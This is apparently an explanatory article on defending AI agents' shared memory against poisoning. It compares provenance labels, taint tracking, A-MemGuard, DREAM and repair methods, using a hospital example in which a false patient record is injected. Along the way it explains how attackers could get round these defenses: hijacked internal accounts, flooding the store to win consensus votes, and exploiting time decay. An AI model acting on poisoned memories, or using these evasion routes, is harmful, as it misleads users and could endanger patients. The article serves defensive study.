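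Memory stores also need maintenance when nobody is attacking them. *MemGuard* (2026) describes a system that stores each experience with the result of checking it, links conflicting records and archives stale ones. The system beat the strongest earlier memory method in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by 2.4 to 7.9 points. The benchmarks measured success at ordinary tasks, not resistance to attackers, but the results suggest that an owner might find such maintenance worthwhile even without a threat of attack.

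### Who wrote it, from what, and who may read it

In a shared memory, a signature covers only part of a record's provenance. A full label on the false record might show that the agent wrote it on 3 March in a session with user 212, that its only source was that user's claim, and that all staff can read it.

With such a label, the hospital could enforce a rule that only its patient registry can change a patient's number. The software would only have to check whether a user's claim is enough to authorise the change, not whether user 212 was telling the truth, so rewording the claim wouldn't help the attacker. For future work, Sunil and colleagues suggest a similar defence that checks redirections between patients against a database users can't alter.

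Limiting who can read new records could also contain the damage. If only user 212 could retrieve records from user 212's sessions until someone had confirmed them, the attacker would have poisoned nobody else's answers. However, the hospital would lose much of the benefit of a shared memory, because the record of one doctor's question could not help answer another doctor's until someone had reviewed it.

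An agent can easily lose provenance labels when it rewrites its memories. In an interview with Help Net Security, Idan Habler of Cisco uses the term "trust laundering" for mixing untrusted data with trusted data until the two are hard to tell apart. For example, a summary of ten notes may include a claim from a web page but list only the agent as its source. Taint tracking prevents this by giving every new record the trust level of its least trusted source. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) presents SENTINEL, a defence that combines provenance labels and taint tracking with a check for forged records of an agent's reasoning.

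Strict taint tracking can soon make the labels useless. Suppose that 5% of an agent's notes come from outside and that each summary draws on ten notes chosen at random. About 40% of the summaries will then contain something from outside:

$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 40\%$$

If the agent then combines ten of these summaries into a longer one, the chance rises to over 99%. Almost everything in its long-term memory would count as untrusted, and the owner would have to ignore the labels or stop using the memory.

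Torra and Bras-Amorós propose that provenance should follow a claim through several agents. If agent A repeats something that B told it, the record would prove that the claim came from B, whereas simple message labels identify only the last sender. Most of this remains a proposal. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists both cryptographic proof of provenance and fine-grained access control for shared memory as open problems. Habler's advice to give memories expiry dates and require explicit authorisation for them is not a test result either.

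### When a search returns it

AM-Sentry has a second stage for memories that get past its saving policy. A language model reads each retrieved memory alongside the user's request. It drops memories that are irrelevant, contradict trusted information, contain instructions that don't come from a trusted source, or contain unverifiable claims from an outside source.

With the strictest saving policy and this screen combined, fewer than 12% of the attacks succeeded from start to finish on the three stronger models, and 20% did on Llama. Without a defence, about 60% succeeded. Torres and colleagues also measured how much the defences reduced performance on questions and tasks from a simulated working week, including some about details that had changed during the week. For A-Mem, the memory system they discuss most fully, the stricter settings lowered the similarity between the agent's answers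 and the reference answers by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent chose the right tool about as often as before. Llama's performance fell more because it also rejected legitimate memories.

That is a good trade-off if it holds outside the laboratory. Torres and colleagues chose the weights in their formulas by intuition, and their attackers knew nothing about the defence. An attacker who knew about it could send the false address from a colleague's hijacked account, because the strictest policy gives internal contacts a source-trust score of 0.8 and untrusted outsiders a score of zero.

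Sunil and colleagues' defence also has a retrieval stage, which ranks records by trust as well as similarity and lowers the trust of older records. Their experiments could hardly test this stage, because the GPT-4o-mini run had no stored records to retrieve and the poisoned records in the Gemini run all had perfect trust scores.

Discounting old records could even help the attacker. Suppose each record's trust score starts at 1.0 and halves every 30 days, and the software ignores records that score below 0.5. An honest record about patient 17 written two months ago would now score 0.25 and be ignored, while a poisoned one written yesterday would still score almost 1.0.

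### Comparing what several memories suggest

All of these checks examine each record mostly by itself, so they can miss a false record that looks harmless. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the retrieved records with each other.

When a request arrives, A-MemGuard retrieves several related memories, four by default. A language model works out how it would answer the request using each memory alone. The software reduces each line of reasoning to a chain of entities and relations, such as "patient 17, has record number, 42". It then scores how far each chain diverges from the rest and discards any memory whose chain diverges too much.

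The software saves the discarded reasoning as a "lesson" in a second store. Before the agent acts, the software compares the agent's plan with these lessons and prompts the agent to reconsider if the plan resembles one. This is meant to stop one mistake from becoming a precedent for others.

Wei and colleagues tested A-MemGuard against AgentPoison on a health-record agent and one that answers general-knowledge questions from the StrategyQA dataset. DPR and REALM are methods of searching the memory. The table gives the rates without and with the defence.

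| Model and search method | Attack success, health records | Attack success, StrategyQA | Accuracy on ordinary health-record questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 100% → 36.2% | 36.0% → 23.3% | 83.0% → 71.3% |
| Llama, DPR | 100% → 36.2% | 48.1% → 42.9% | 62.5% → 63.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 100% → 12.8% | 28.2% → 18.0% | 76.6% → 75.1% |
| Llama, REALM | 100% → 6.4% | 53.8% → 34.4% | 48.9% → 39.2% |

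The paper's abstract claims that the defence reduces attack success by over 95% with minimal drawbacks. That figure fits the retrieval step on health records, where the share of attacks that got a poisoned record through fell from 100% to about 2%. The end-to-end reductions in the table are smaller, especially on StrategyQA, and the health-record agent lost about 10 points of accuracy in two of the four setups. The health-record attack rates in the table are all multiples of 1/47, so they apparently come from only 47 questions.

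A-MemGuard did better than the alternatives against MINJA. On exam questions, it cut the attack's success rate from about 67% to 26% with GPT-4o-mini and from 66% to 23% with Llama. Three filters that examine records one at a time lowered it by at most 10 points. In a team of agents given misinformation, A-MemGuard raised the share of tasks completed from 80% to 95%.

Retrieving more memories made the defence stronger. With Llama on health records, the attack succeeded 42% of the time when the software retrieved two memories and 4% when it retrieved eight. A larger search is more likely to include a poisoned record, but it also provides more clean records to compare the poisoned one with. Sunil and colleagues' tests of MINJA did not compare records in this way, and retrieving more memories helped the attacker.

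Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on newer models in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, with mixed results. With GPT-5.4-mini, AgentPoison still succeeded against A-MemGuard 65% of the time on one hospital database, but only 12% of the time on another. On StrategyQA, A-MemGuard stopped every MINJA attack with Claude Haiku 4.5 but let 69% through with GPT-5.4-mini. Liu and colleagues were testing a rival defence of their own, so they had less reason to tune A-MemGuard carefully.

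### When the poison is in the majority

Suppose the doctor asks about patient 17 and the software retrieves four records. The clean ones lead to patient 17's data and the poisoned ones to patient 42's. A-MemGuard can measure a record's divergence in several ways. A simple one is the share of the other three records that lead to a different patient. The software discards any record that scores above 0.5.

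| Retrieved records | Score of each honest record | Score of each poisoned record | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 honest, 1 poisoned | 0.33 | 1.00 | 3 honest |
| 2 honest, 2 poisoned | 0.67 | 0.67 | nothing |
| 1 honest, 3 poisoned | 1.00 | 0.33 | 3 poisoned |

In the last case, the defence removes the only correct record. It also saves the correct reasoning as a lesson, so the next time the agent plans to look up patient 17 under the right number, the software prompts it to reconsider. Deleting the three poisoned records later wouldn't stop this unless somebody also cleared the lesson.

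Wei and colleagues assume that an attacker controls only a small part of the memory. Even then, the vote can fail, because only the retrieved records take part in it. In the earlier hospital example, 95% of the records in the store were clean, but those retrieved for one patient were all poisoned. An attacker can also flood the store with forged entries until they form the consensus, as in the FARMA attack. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* describes this attack and reports that A-MemGuard fails against it, though it works against attacks that inject few records, such as MemoryGraft.

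Some memories can't be checked by comparison. *MemForm* (2026) reports that a comparison is undefined when the search returns a single record, so its adapted version of A-MemGuard skips the check in that case. Torres and colleagues add that memories of plain facts, such as a colleague's address, contain no reasoning to compare.

In *MemShield*, Deshmukh and Das look at metadata instead, arguing that coordinated attacks show up there even when the content looks normal. For instance, if one account wrote all three poisoned records about patient 17 within an hour, the software could count them as one vote. An attacker with several accounts could still win the vote, but with more effort.

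### Weakening suspect records

Liu and colleagues' own defence, DREAM, makes the search less likely to return suspect records instead of deleting them. Each record has a weight between 0 and 1, which multiplies its similarity score. Between tasks, the software adds a little random noise to every record's embedding and computes a stability score from the result. Records with unusually low stability scores lose weight in each round, while stable records that have proved useful regain it, so a wrongly suspected record can recover.

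In tests on GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, DREAM held AgentPoison below 6% and MINJA to 12% or less. It also took less than half as long as A-MemGuard, which reasons separately about every retrieved record.

It is less clear why DREAM works. The software flags a record if its score is more than $\eta$ standard deviations below the average. Suppose that all honest records have one score and that a share $p$ of the store is poisoned and has a lower one. The rule then catches the poisoned records only if

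$$p < \frac{1}{1+\eta^2}$$

This means less than half the store if $\eta$ is 1, and less than a fifth if $\eta$ is 2. Unlike A-MemGuard's vote, this limit applies to the whole store, so an attacker couldn't get around it by targeting a patient with few records. But random noise disturbs a short embedding more than a long one regardless of the text's content, so there is no obvious reason for it to single out false records.

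Liu and colleagues' method may also work less well on a different store, because it depends heavily on how the parts of its stability score combine. The score is the sum of three parts. In one of their own tests, on a hospital database, AgentPoison succeeded about 2–4% of the time when they used only the first part or only the second, but 77% of the time when they used those two together.

### After somebody finds the poison

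Suppose a doctor notices on 20 March that patient 17's drug list is wrong. If the agent logs which records it retrieves for each answer, an investigator can find the false record and use its label to trace it to the session of 3 March. Without these logs, the investigator would have little evidence. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* points out that the injection looks like a normal write and the later harm looks like a normal read, so no single session contains evidence of both.

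The investigator then has to find everything the agent derived from the record. Suppose the agent has stored 400 records since its last backup on 1 March. One is the false record, and 15 more come from sessions in which the agent retrieved it. The agent has sent three of those 15 to a pharmacy's agent. Deleting only the false record leaves the other 15, any of which might repeat the error. In the MemoryDojo tests, agents often retrieved such copies. Restoring the backup removes all 16 but also loses the other 384 records. Neither option removes the three records sent to the pharmacy's agent.

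Tracing would let the hospital remove just the 16 records and warn the pharmacy about its three. It requires the software to note, whenever it writes a record, which earlier records were in the context. Someone would still have to review the 15, because the agent may have had the false record in its context without using it. If the records are in a hash chain, deleting an entry breaks the chain, so the software would have to add an entry that retracts the old one and make sure that searches exclude the old one.

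Tools for the simpler kind of repair already exist. According to Vectorize's *Agent Memory Guard vs Hindsight Memory Defense*, software from the security organisation OWASP compares memory with stored fingerprints and can restore an earlier snapshot. Vectorize, which promotes its own memory defence, gives no test results for these functions.

In a 2026 preprint from a different group, *Memory Poisoning Propagation and Repair Mechanism in Multi-Agent Collaborative Environments*, Liu, Xu and colleagues tested repair across several agents. Their system builds a graph that links each memory to any that reused or cited it. It estimates how likely each memory is to be poisoned, then isolates suspect memories, rewrites them or resolves their conflicts with others, depending on how many links separate them from the source.

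One paper reports a test of repair across agents on 60 simulated tasks with about 210,000 memories, 12,000 of them poisoned. The share of actions that went wrong fell from 15.6% to 2.3%, and the poison spread between agents 78.1% less on average. This is the most direct evidence that such repair can work, but it comes from one simulation, and the paper hasn't been peer-reviewed.

If the system followed the published formula for choosing what to repair, it would repair the copies of a poisoned record but leave the original in place. The formula adds 0.5 times the probability that a record is poisoned, 0.3 times its distance from the source and 0.2 times its conflict with other knowledge, with all three measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The system repairs a record if the total is at least 0.75. The original poisoned record is at distance zero, so it can score at most 0.7. The paper elsewhere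 describes isolating records at the source, so the actual software may work differently.

The rewriting step could also introduce new errors, because the system replaces a suspect memory with a neural network's reconstruction. That may be good enough for a robot's notes on a path it took, but a hospital would want the original drug list rather than a plausible reconstruction.

All the agents in the simulation belonged to one system, which could change any of their memories. But the hospital can't edit the memory of the pharmacy's agent. It can only send a warning telling the agent to delete three of its records, and an attacker might send the same message.
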